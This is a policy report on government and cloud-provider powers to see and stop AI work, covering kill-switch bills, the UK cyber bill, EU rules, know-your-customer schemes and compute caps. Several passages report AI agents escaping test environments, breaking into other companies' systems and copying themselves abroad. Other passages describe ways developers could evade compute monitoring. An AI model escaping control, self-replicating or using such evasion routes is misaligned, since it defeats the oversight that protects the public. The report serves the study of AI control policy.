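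Anthropic has circulated a much narrower proposal, a confidential draft bill that Politico published in October. To block a model, the government would have to show a court that the model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. This would protect companies from arbitrary orders, but it would also delay any government action until after a court case, the slowest part of the emergency response. The Next Web reported that the draft would also override some state laws, and Anthropic promised to rewrite that part after safety advocates objected.

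California may act before Congress does. In September Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order to advance the creation of an AI kill switch, and in November his administration recommended wider powers. Under these proposals, the state would set minimum safety standards and require independent testing both during training and before release. It could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit how far companies let AI systems improve themselves. The governor-elect has promised to work on the recommendations with the legislature from January 2027.

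Federal bills would make data centres above 50 MW report their energy use, to help utilities and regulators plan for demand. The reports could also show where the largest AI sites are, which the federal government no longer has a right to know under the 2023 order. But they would not distinguish training from inference, or AI from other computing. The threshold would also miss some important sites, since a developer with the newest chips could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP at a much smaller site.

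| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Would it reveal AI work? | Could it stop AI work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | Not its main purpose | Yes, through the developer |
| SAFE AI Act | Published outline | Yes, through company reports | Yes, in an emergency |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bill | Not its main purpose | Yes, by banning or pausing development |
| Anthropic's draft | Under revision | Partly, through outside evaluators | Yes, if a court agrees |
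| California's recommendations | Awaiting legislation | Yes, through independent testing | Yes, in an emergency |
| Energy reporting above 50 MW | Bills | No, only electricity use | No |

None of these proposals is law. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any federal bill it has not passed by then will lapse unless a member reintroduces it.

### When to use a shutdown power

A shutdown law also has to define an emergency. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and no consistent approach among companies' safety frameworks. The Bureau of AI makes the same complaint about the November proposals. Under wording such as "serious and immediate danger", an official has to decide under pressure what evidence is enough.

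The right response also depends on the incident. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) compares AI shutdowns with the emergency systems that halt refineries and chemical plants. Officials could disconnect one chip or a whole data centre, and block one internet address or many. If a criminal is using a commercial model, the developer may only need to close an account. If an agent has escaped unnoticed, several companies might have to act together. Officials would need to find the source of the problem, choose the least disruptive measure that would work, contact whoever can carry it out and check that it had worked.

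Some critics worry more about giving officials the power at all. *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* (Frazier, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, warns that fear of AI catastrophe could make it normal for officials to invoke emergency powers before there is an emergency. The Washington Examiner opinion article *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) is even more hostile to the idea. Hackers or a foreign government could plausibly gain control of a switch that works on every copy of a widely used model, and turn off services that hospitals and businesses rely on.

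These objections are stronger against a broad power than a narrow one. A law could require several officials to approve a shutdown, limit it to a few days and have a judge review it immediately afterwards, to avoid delaying the first response. The public may support a power of this kind. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, cite a poll in which six in ten American adults rated the chance that AI will someday destroy humanity as at least a moderate risk, and half wanted a pause in development. But Klaassen and Frazier think it remains dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when using it would be justified.

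### Local votes

While Congress debates these powers, local governments are already stopping data centres, mostly before anyone builds them. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures to restrict data centres, by CNBC's count. They sided against the data centres in nearly every one, and the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents were concerned mainly about electricity bills, water and air pollution. Other places have imposed moratoriums, or temporary bans on construction. Korolov (2026) reports in *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting* that such bans and power shortages are delaying projects around the world.

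Local votes are therefore a form of control over compute that doesn't need a technology company's consent. If enough places refuse data centres, AI developers will get new computing capacity later or pay more for it, which people who want AI development to slow down might welcome. But a local ban blocks sites for storing photographs as well as sites for training frontier models, and a company can often build in another county, state or country instead. In *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*, Turner Lee and West argue that governments still need to hold the companies accountable.

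Local governments could get more influence over data centres by attaching conditions when they approve them. To protect residents' electricity supply, the AI Now Institute's *Infrastructure Risk* recommends that cities keep a binding right to reduce or temporarily shut off a data centre's power in an emergency such as a heatwave, though they may need the agreement of utilities or state regulators. A state could add a safety condition at the same stage, such as requiring applicants for very large grid connections to disclose whether they plan to train AI models and to name someone who can shut the site down, including its generators, at any hour. Companies would have a strong reason to agree because they can't open without the connection, whereas a council or utility has much less to bargain with once the data centre is running.

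## Countries that host data centres run by foreign firms, or host none

Britain hosts AI chips and has a government institute that tests the most advanced models, but foreign companies run its large AI cloud regions. During 2026 Parliament considered whether ministers should be able to order such data centres to shut down, but that power had not become law by early December.

### Which data centres the British bill covers

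The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill updates Britain's 2018 rules for protecting the computer networks behind essential services such as energy, health and drinking water. It adds data centres to those services. A minister told the House of Lords that patient records and financial systems depend on data centres, according to the debate published by Westminster Brief.

The bill measures a data centre by its rated IT load, the maximum power its computing equipment is designed to use. The rules cover sites that serve other organisations from 1 MW, and sites that a company runs only for itself from 10 MW. One megawatt can supply about 98 H100 servers, or nearly 800 chips. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) includes a proposal by Baroness Kidron, an independent peer, to let the communications regulator Ofcom include smaller sites if an incident there would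 seriously affect the economy or daily life.

The 1 MW threshold would cover most commercial AI data centres, but a developer could do a large training run in its own building without reaching the 10 MW threshold. With NVIDIA's Rubin chips and 8-bit numbers, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP over 90 days needs about 4.6 MW. A commercial data centre that rented out space for this run would be regulated, while a developer using its own building could do a run twice that size in the same time and remain below the threshold.

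Regulated operators would have to secure their networks and report serious incidents. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) explains that they would have 24 hours to send a first notice and 72 hours to send a full report, with copies to the National Cyber Security Centre. They would then have to tell the customers likely to have been harmed. Operators would have to report some incidents that hadn't yet disrupted a service. The government still wouldn't learn what a customer is training, because a training run that goes to plan isn't an incident.

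The bill also lets ministers give regulated companies directions for national security reasons. A minister might try to use one to have an operator disconnect a dangerous AI system, but an operator that had never prepared for this might not be able to do it quickly.

### Sobel's shutdown clause

Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a more specific power before the Commons debated the bill in June 2026. He worked on it with ControlAI, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation. Eleven other MPs supported it, including Conservatives and a member of the Welsh party Plaid Cymru, but the government did not endorse it, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*.

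Sobel's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would have let ministers make regulations allowing the Secretary of State, a senior minister, to order the shutdown of a data centre or of an AI system in one. The power would not have existed until ministers made those regulations. The clause did not require a judge or regulator to approve the order first.

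The minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe three things:

1. Something had compromised the security or operation of a relevant computer network.
2. An AI system "used or deployed by a data centre" had caused or contributed to this, whether or not a person was directing it.
3. The compromise posed a catastrophic risk, meaning a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security or defence, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

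"Reasonable grounds" is a sensible standard for an emergency, when officials can't wait for proof. The second condition is harder to meet than it looks, because the clause counts an AI system as used or deployed only if it is available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to providers of essential services. ControlAI's chief executive, Andrea Miotti, said the power would also help if someone were developing superintelligent AI in Britain, but the wording makes that doubtful, since a model still in training is available to neither group. The clause might also not cover an agent that one company runs for its own purposes, like the one in the Brown University example.

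The clause gave more attention to preparation than most American proposals do. Regulations would have to require the operators of AI data centres to:

- have the equipment needed to carry out a shutdown order;
- give the minister a secure way to contact them;
- hold regular emergency exercises;
- report the incident and take steps to prevent another before they restarted.

The clause left the choice of equipment to the regulations. That choice would matter greatly, because a switch that cut only grid power would leave the generators running.

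Failing to meet these requirements would be a criminal offence. If the minister reasonably believed that an operator was committing this offence or was about to, the minister or an appointed person could close the premises, turn off the systems or take any other necessary action. Officials could therefore act against an operator that refused to cooperate, whereas the Brown researchers expected American officials to need a court order in that situation.

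After intervening directly, the government would have to give the company written reasons and tell it of its right to appeal to the High Court. The court could confirm, change or cancel the measures and order compensation. Because the appeal comes afterwards, it would not delay the response. The clause gave companies this right after direct intervention but not after an ordinary shutdown order, though a company could presumably ask a court to review that too. The minister would also have to report to Parliament within seven days of an order and try to arrange a debate in each house.

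The minister would also publish guidance on how planning and licensing authorities could use their existing powers to help. A council might, for example, make shutdown equipment a condition of planning permission. Every six months, the minister would report on possible causes of an AI emergency, including autonomous cyberattacks and superintelligent AI. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* suggests that the amendment's definition of superintelligence could be the first in law. But the term appears only in the list of report subjects and would not affect when a minister could act.

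### The Lords proposal and the government's answer

The Commons passed the bill on 16 June without Sobel's clause. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a revised version in the Lords in August. He called the powers a "vital safety net" against a runaway system. A committee of peers began work on the bill on 1 September. By then, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had admitted that AI agents had escaped test environments and breached other companies, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (2026).

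Clement-Jones's main change was to include AI providers, meaning anyone who makes an AI system available on a substantial scale. Like data centre operators, they would need shutdown equipment, a secure line to the minister and emergency exercises. Including providers is useful because they can stop a particular model, which a data centre's owner may be unable to do without turning off every other customer's machines.

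His version also set a maximum penalty of two years in prison, a fine, or both. The text the UK Parliament published on 14 August had a drafting mistake. Adding the penalties had changed the numbering, so the provision on appeals referred to the penalties instead of the minister's powers. Peers could have corrected this easily, but winning agreement was harder because that committee can change a bill only if nobody objects.

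Late amendments would let UK ministers restrict the use of risky technology suppliers in critical infrastructure (Townsend, 2026, *UK Moves to Block High-Risk Tech Suppliers From Critical Infrastructure*). As of 4 September, ministers were also exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threaten national security (Howse, 2026, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*).

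The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament on 12 October that the government was considering how the bill could deal with loss of control. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) mentioned near-miss reporting and ways to learn from AI incidents. He also said officials were planning how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm, but he did not promise a power to shut down data centres.

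A week later the UK government proposed an amendment to help it understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Regulations would set out the details after consultation with industry, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

According to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, the amendment would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, make them run their own tests and penalise those that refused. If a British energy company or data centre used an AI model, the model's developer could come under the bill as a critical supplier, even if the model was open-weight and the British company had downloaded it. The developer might be a Chinese company that didn't know it had a British user, and Britain would have little means of making it cooperate.

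Sobel's clause relied on Britain's control of its territory, whereas the government's amendment relies on legal authority over developers. Inspections and tests could reveal a dangerous model before it caused harm, but they are much less useful for stopping one that is already out of control.

### What had passed by December

The bill was close to becoming law in early December. The Commons considered the Lords' changes on 24 November, and the Lords were due to consider the Commons' response on 7 December, Business Quarter reported. The government's amendment was more likely to survive than Clement-Jones's, since the government has a large majority in the Commons. Even if it survives, companies won't know exactly what they have to do until ministers write the regulations.

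On 16 November the Lords' National Resilience Committee said the bill lacked necessary security standards and urged ministers to regulate more organisations (Martin, 2026, *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*). The committee was mainly concerned about attacks by Russia, China and Iran. Such legislation is also slow. The bill had been in development for more than five years, and leading AI models changed several times while Parliament was debating it.

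### If the model also runs abroad

A British shutdown order would work best against an AI system that runs only in Britain. Large AI services usually run in several countries, so if a minister closed a British data centre, the provider could redirect requests to another one and users might notice only a slower service. An AI agent that had copied itself to a server in another country would keep running there.

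An AI agent running in a Texas data centre could attack British hospitals. British officials could disconnect the hospitals' machines or ask internet companies to block the attack, but closing a British data centre would not stop it, because the only machines involved in Britain would be the hospitals' own.

Clement-Jones's clause might have helped more in this case. It covered AI systems available in Britain, wherever they ran, so on paper a minister could have ordered an American company to stop a model running on American machines. The company would have to take the order seriously if it had staff or assets in Britain, as several leading developers do. Google DeepMind, whose parent company is American, has its headquarters in London. But a company could probably satisfy the minister by cutting off British users, which wouldn't stop an attack from abroad.

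The United States is in a much stronger position, as its 2026 order to Anthropic showed. In an emergency involving an American model, the British government's fastest option might be to contact the developer and the US government.

Britain also depends on AI companies and the US government for its knowledge of new models. Its AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical specialists and tests leading models before release. Narayan said in October that the government had been working with both to keep this access, and that the institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Because ministers have to negotiate to keep this access, it is weaker than a legal right. The October amendment might give them such a right, at least for models that critical services use.

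Using a shutdown power against an AI system that runs in several countries would still reduce the computing power available to it and could protect data held at the British site. But closing the whole site could do serious damage by cutting off other customers, such as hospitals and banks. The bill treats data centres as essential services because these customers need them to stay on. Ministers would therefore have good reason to shut down only the AI system if the operator or provider could isolate it.

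### Dependence on foreign technology

Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, welcomed the proposed kill switch but said it "only solves half the problem". He told ITPro that foreign governments and technology companies already have a kill switch over British infrastructure, because Britain relies on their services. He wants the government to buy British technology first. In a survey by Proton, a Swiss company that competes with American online services, 74% of respondents worried about losing access to services.

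Boost and Proton would both gain business if customers moved away from American providers. They are right that a power to shut machines down does not help keep them running. Boost's claim that reducing reliance on foreign companies is the best way to eliminate "existential security risks" is much less convincing, because a British-owned data centre could run a dangerous model just as easily as an American-owned one. Britain can already send police to either, and both would almost certainly use American chips.

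In June, the Commons voted 255 to 77 against a proposed clause that would have made the government publish a strategy for reducing the risks of foreign interference and reliance on foreign technology, partly by supporting British suppliers (Valerie Vaz MP, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). MPs also debated a review of regulated companies that foreign states own or control (Westminster Brief, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). That review might have covered a Chinese state-owned operator but not Amazon or Microsoft, which are private companies.

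Smith draws the opposite lesson from Britain's dependence, arguing that a country without its own developer of general-purpose models needs quick access to foreign ones, which new rules could delay. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU. Britain has no general AI law, so other causes must explain at least some of the delays. The research also doesn't show how much harm they did. Still, a developer could leave the British market more easily than the American one, which limits how much British ministers can demand.

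### Three other positions

The European Union, the United Arab Emirates and Peru each have a different mix of the six layers of control:

| Layer | Britain | European Union | United Arab Emirates | Peru |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Territory | Yes | Yes, through its member states | Yes | No major AI cloud region |
| Ownership of operators | A few smaller companies | A few companies | Partly, through G42 | No |
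| Legal authority | Over business in Britain, perhaps soon over foreign developers | Over any company that offers AI in the EU | Strong at home, weak over American partners | Over business in Peru |
| Chip supply | No | No | No | No |
| Knowledge | Model tests, with incident reports to come | Developers' documents and energy reports | Probably good at G42's own sites | Very little |
| Ability to stop a system | Physical access, but no specific law | Member states can enter sites, and the EU can restrict sales | Yes, on its territory | Can only try to block access |

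The EU has few large cloud companies and makes up for this with regulation. The AI Act applies to companies that offer models in the EU, wherever their data centres are. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information, test a model, require the provider to restrict it or withdraw it from the EU market, and fine providers that refuse.

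This gives the Commission more legal authority over an American developer than Britain has under current law. But a company that withdraws a model from Europe can still run it elsewhere, and the Commission has no police force to send to a data centre. National governments control the police and most decisions about land and electricity, so if a dangerous system were running in both Ireland and Germany, both governments might have to act at the same time.

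Data centres in the EU with at least 500 kW of installed computing power, half the lower threshold in the British bill, must report their energy and water use to an EU database each year. Officials can't tell from these reports whether a site is training AI models.

The United Arab Emirates has less influence over foreign developers but is building much larger sites. In May 2025 it agreed with the United States to build a 5 GW AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The first major project there is Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster being built by the Emirati company G42 and due to be operated by OpenAI and Oracle. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the country's national security adviser, so the government has little need for a reporting law to find out what the company is doing. It would also face fewer legal obstacles than a British minister in sending officials into a data centre.

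The chips need American export licences. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of NVIDIA's GB300 chips if it met strict security and reporting requirements. Humain, a Saudi company, received the same allowance. At 2.5 kW per chip, NVIDIA's figure for its newer Rubin system, a 1 GW site would hold about 400,000 chips, more than eleven times the number G42 was allowed. The UAE therefore needs repeated American approval to fill its new sites.

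This gives the US government influence over the data centres even though they are abroad, because it can refuse a company's next licence if the company breaks the conditions of the last one. Through the reporting conditions, American officials may also learn more about some chips in Abu Dhabi than they know about chips in Virginia, now that the federal reporting duty has ended. The UAE would find it hard to use Chinese chips instead without risking its American supply. G42's chief executive said in 2023 that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it couldn't work with both sides.

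However, American officials cannot use the licences to switch off chips that have already arrived. To stop a particular AI system in Abu Dhabi, they would have to go through OpenAI, Oracle or another American company with access to it, or ask the Emirati government. If G42 ran the site by itself, they could only ask the Emirati government.

None of the nine cloud providers in the second Oxford census offered AI chips in Peru. Smaller local machines may exist, but the country had no major AI cloud region where its officials could inspect or stop a model.

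Peru has an AI law, passed in 2023, and can apply it to companies that do business there. It can also decide which AI systems its own ministries and hospitals use. If a foreign service became dangerous, the government could order internet providers to block it. This might stop most ordinary users, but it would do little against an agent that was attacking Peruvian networks from a changing set of foreign addresses. To have the agent shut down, Peru would need help from the country where it was running or the company that ran it, and Peru has little to offer either in return.

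## Legal duties on cloud providers and AI developers

A government that owns no data centres can still regulate the companies that run or use them. It could require a cloud provider to identify its customers, or an AI developer to test its models and report accidents. Most AI safety laws so far put duties only on developers. Proposals to put duties on cloud providers have made less progress, although providers hold records that a dishonest developer would find hard to falsify.

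### Four roles for a cloud provider

Governments often require private companies to check their customers. Airlines verify identities and refuse to carry some passengers, and banks report suspicious payments. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that cloud providers could do a similar job for AI by securing systems, keeping records, verifying customers' claims and enforcing rules. Few companies can supply enough chips for a frontier training run, so a regulator would supervise far fewer firms than a banking regulator does.

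In the security role, providers would guard buildings, machines and networks to prevent anyone from stealing a model or disrupting services that depend on it. Heim and colleagues think customers of a careful provider can already keep out most opportunistic attackers if they also protect their own software and accounts, but they almost certainly can't keep out state-backed hackers.

Record keeping is the easiest role for cloud providers, since they already store most of the relevant data for billing. A regulator could ask for one customer's records after an accident or use anonymous totals to follow national trends.

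Verification means comparing what customers claim with how they use the machines. A developer might say it is training several small models when it is training one large model that the law requires it to report. The provider could check which of the two fits the pattern of use.

A provider acting as an enforcer could withhold chips until a developer proves that it has told the government about a large training run. It could also slow down a suspicious job during an investigation or close the customer's account. Providers can already close accounts, but they can't normally stop a particular model, because they can't tell which models a customer is running.

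Google and Meta run their own data centres, so for much of their work the provider and the customer are the same company. Heim and colleagues want the duties to cover this internal use too. But a company that checks itself has a conflict of interest, so a government would probably need outside auditors for these cases.

### Know-your-customer rules

A know-your-customer rule requires a business to establish who its customers are. Banks have followed such rules for decades. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) propose a version for cloud providers in the United States.

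The government would set a threshold of total compute, at first about as much as it took to train GPT-4, and review it regularly. Providers would track each customer's use and start checks before the customer reached the threshold. They would then have to:

- confirm the company's registration, directors and beneficial owners, meaning the people who control it or own at least 25% of it;
- ask what the compute is for;
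- watch for changes, such as a customer that said it would run a finished model but seems to be training a new one;
- report customers that match a high-risk profile set by the government, for example because nobody can tell where their money comes from;
- refuse customers that the government has barred.

Egan and Heim add that identity checks could stop an AI agent from renting computers for itself, because the customer would have to be a real person or company. But an escaped agent may need only a few dozen chips to run a copy of itself, far too few to reach a threshold designed for frontier training. To stop it, providers would have to check the identity of much smaller customers, which would cost more and intrude on many more people.

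Banking history suggests that passing a rule isn't enough to secure compliance. American regulators hardly enforced the reporting duties in the Bank Secrecy Act from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. Customers also became more evasive. Banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, so some people split their money into smaller amounts. Congress later made this practice, called structuring, a crime.

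Compliance is expensive too. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion fighting financial crime in 2022. A cloud scheme would cost much less, though, because it would apply to only a few very large customers.

### What a provider can and cannot see

Providers charge for AI chips by the hour, so they can calculate the largest training run a customer could have done without looking at its work. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 H100s for 30 days, which is 7.2 million chip-hours. At the chips' top speed, this gives:

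10,000 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 2.6 million seconds ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

At 40% utilisation, the total is about 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act. But the customer's invoice doesn't show whether they trained one large model, trained twenty small ones or ran a model to answer users' questions.

Other data help to distinguish these cases. Besides sending little traffic to the internet, frontier training keeps many chips busy at a steady rate and produces regular patterns of traffic between machines. Heim and colleagues interviewed staff at six commercial providers and found that many already collect such data to improve their services.

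| Information | What it can show | Can the provider see it? | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details | Who the customer is | Yes | Often |
| Chips rented and hours used | The most compute the customer could have used | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Power use and network traffic | Whether the work looks like training | Yes | Partly, by making the work slower |
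| How busy each chip is | How much compute the customer really used | Often | Partly, by making the work slower |
| Code, training data and model | What the model is and what it learned from | Not normally | The provider has no access to begin with |

A provider can't tell from its usual records whether a customer is training a model to design proteins or to write poetry, or whether the customer has done the safety tests it promised. Some providers also offer "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to look at a customer's data. Heim and colleagues hope the same technology will one day let customers prove facts about their work without revealing the rest.

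Software can also sort jobs automatically. In one study that Heim and colleagues cite, a program trained on records of more than 3,000 jobs told AI workloads apart across ten model designs with 95% accuracy. The researchers had run most of the jobs themselves, on a small range of machines, so real customers' jobs would probably be harder to classify.

Even 95% accuracy may not be enough. If 1,000 large jobs include ten training runs that the law covers, and the program misclassifies 5% of those runs and 5% of the other jobs, it will flag nine or ten of the covered runs along with about 50 other jobs. A provider would need to investigate before reporting anyone. Providers could manage this if the law covered only their largest customers, but not if it covered everyone who rents a GPU.

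A developer could start a training run with one provider and finish it with another so that neither sees the whole, much as people split bank deposits to stay below a reporting threshold, which is known as structuring. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to measure how fast a customer could compute, as well as the total computation it uses. A customer that rented enough chips to pass the threshold within a few months would then attract attention even if it left early. Providers could also share information with each other, but American competition law may restrict this, so Egan and Heim ask the government to publish guidance on what is allowed.

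### What became of the American proposal

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a know-your-customer rule that would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any that trained highly capable models. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the scheme to American customers, whose models could also be dangerous.

The department had not finalised the rule when President Trump returned to office in January 2025. Trump revoked President Biden's AI order, which was one of the proposal's two legal foundations. The other, an order Trump had signed in January 2021 to stop foreign hackers from using American servers, did not depend on Biden's. The United States has since limited Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, but this doesn't give officials a general record of who is training large models.

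The California Legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024. The bill would have required anyone running a large computing cluster to have written procedures for customers who rented enough compute to train a model covered by the bill. Governor Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it focused on the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

The failure of the federal rule also matters to other countries, because American companies run much of the AI compute outside the United States. A duty on those companies could have produced records about data centres in dozens of countries. A small country that imposed the same duty alone would cover only providers that do business there, and developers could avoid it by renting chips elsewhere. Heim and colleagues expect any such scheme to fail in the long run unless many countries adopt it.

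### Compute and revenue thresholds in law

The laws that have passed leave cloud providers aside and regulate developers, using compute, revenue or both to decide which ones.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold for other reasons, such as its number of business users. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

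California's SB 53 sets thresholds for both computing power and company revenue. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure. All developers of such models have some duties, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a full safety framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage (ETO AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). To count, the incident must involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

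The revenue test was added late. According to a California Assembly committee analysis from July 2025, amendments set the threshold at $100 million to spare small start-ups; the final figure is $500 million. The same amendments would have made developers disclose whether they could still shut down a model in an emergency. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the law.

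New York changed the threshold in its RAISE Act from spending on compute to annual revenue. The version that the state senate passed in 2025 applied to companies that had spent over $100 million on compute to train advanced models, according to Senator Andrew Gounardes' *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*. The law that takes effect in January 2027 applies to companies that both develop frontier models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue, The Paypers reported in November 2026.

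Illinois adopted a similar law in July 2026 that also requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. This is the first such requirement in any American state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

| Law | Who has the main duties | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models above 10²⁵ FLOP | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | Commission can enforce since August 2026 |
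| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP with revenue above $500 million | Published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protection | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Similar to the other states, plus annual independent audits | January 2027, audits from 2028 |

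A revenue test is easy to apply and exempts university researchers, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. A start-up that has raised billions of dollars but sells nothing, or a foreign developer that gives its models away, could train a frontier model and stay below the $500 million threshold. A compute test would catch both, although it weakens over time as training costs fall.

The penalties differ even more than the thresholds. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation. The EU's maximum for general-purpose models is €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the EU maximum would be $600 million.

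### California's plan for compute reports and caps

None of these laws requires a company to disclose how much of its compute it uses to make models more capable and how much it uses to make them safe, but a Californian bill would. Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 7 December 2026, as a new legislative session opened. Becker's web page, *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers*, is dated 4 December, but White, in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, dates the press conference to 7 December.

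California's proposed Keeping Human Control of AI Act would require developers to publish monthly reports on how they divide their compute between reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers. Independent evaluators would verify the reports. The bill would also let the governor's Office of Emergency Services limit the compute companies devote to frontier research and set a minimum share for reducing risks, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* reports that the office would first have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options.

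The main worry behind SB 27 is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable successors with less and less human help. Earlier in 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the lawmakers behind the Californian, New York and Illinois laws asked leading companies to agree to slow AI development until safety research caught up. A press release from Senator Scott Wiener, one of the three lawmakers, says outsiders should verify the agreement. The bill would let the state impose a slower pace if companies didn't agree on one.

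Two limits would begin on 1 April 2027, according to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*:

- A cap on the percentage of its compute that a company may use for frontier research and development, including training, experiments and running AI agents.
- A waiting period after the company last changed a model's parameters. During this time it could train, test and sell the model, or use it for safety and security work, but not use it to automate frontier research.

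Press reports mostly describe the cap as a limit on self-improving AI. Lifland and colleagues read it much more broadly and say it would cover ordinary training runs directed by people. They support the bill because they want to slow AI development, and they advised one of its sponsors, the Secure AI Project.

The limits would apply to developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and have trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Because the bill counts spending instead of revenue, it would cover well-funded start-ups that have no products to sell. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), Becker said the bill would apply to the five fastest-moving companies but did not name them. The state would review both limits every quarter.

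How much the cap slowed companies would depend on the percentage. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly in 2025 between R&D and serving users, so a 60% cap would have changed little for the company. A 25% cap would have halved its R&D compute, at least until it built more data centres.

Even a strict cap would allow very large training runs. If a developer with the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s could use only a quarter of them for research, the remaining 375,000 could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about eight days at 40% utilisation. The cap would mainly reduce how many runs and experiments a developer could do in a year. The developer could also raise its research allowance by building more capacity and using it to serve more customers. In *RTFB*, a commentator's reading of the bill, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the state could potentially go further and set absolute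 limits on how far or how fast capabilities advance.

Checking the reports could be the hardest part. Data on power and network traffic can help to separate training from inference, but running an AI agent to do research for its own developer is also inference, and it uses chips in much the same way as running one for a paying customer. An evaluator would need the company's internal records of who started each job and why. A company close to its cap would have a reason to label research as customer service or safety work. Focal News reported that the state has not yet worked out what independent evaluation would cost.

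The April date is ambitious because legislators don't return in earnest until 4 January, and a Californian law normally takes effect the following January unless two-thirds of each house vote to bring it into force sooner. Congress could also block the bill. Newsweek reported that a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, would for three years override state laws on the development of AI models, though nobody had formally introduced it.

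Mowshowitz endorses SB 27 but says he would not have endorsed such a bill a year earlier, for fear that officials would apply it badly or too aggressively. He is more confident about a companion bill, AB 1, under which state-chosen evaluators would examine large developers. AB 1 would also let the emergency office suspend a model's training, use or release.

### When access to a market gives leverage

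California could regulate a great deal of compute outside the state, because the reporting duty falls on companies rather than data centres. Anthropic, for example, has its headquarters in San Francisco and uses data centres in Indiana and Tennessee, which its compute reports would presumably have to include.

Few governments have leading developers within their borders. Lehdonvirta and colleagues note that a government can instead control access to a market that developers want to sell in, as the EU does. They also warn that rules about machines abroad are hard to enforce and that other states may contest them.

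Italy tested this kind of leverage at the end of March 2023, when its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, then restored it about four weeks later after explaining its use of data more clearly and adding an age check. Italy had no control over the machines, but OpenAI wanted Italian customers, other European regulators were watching, and the changes cost little.

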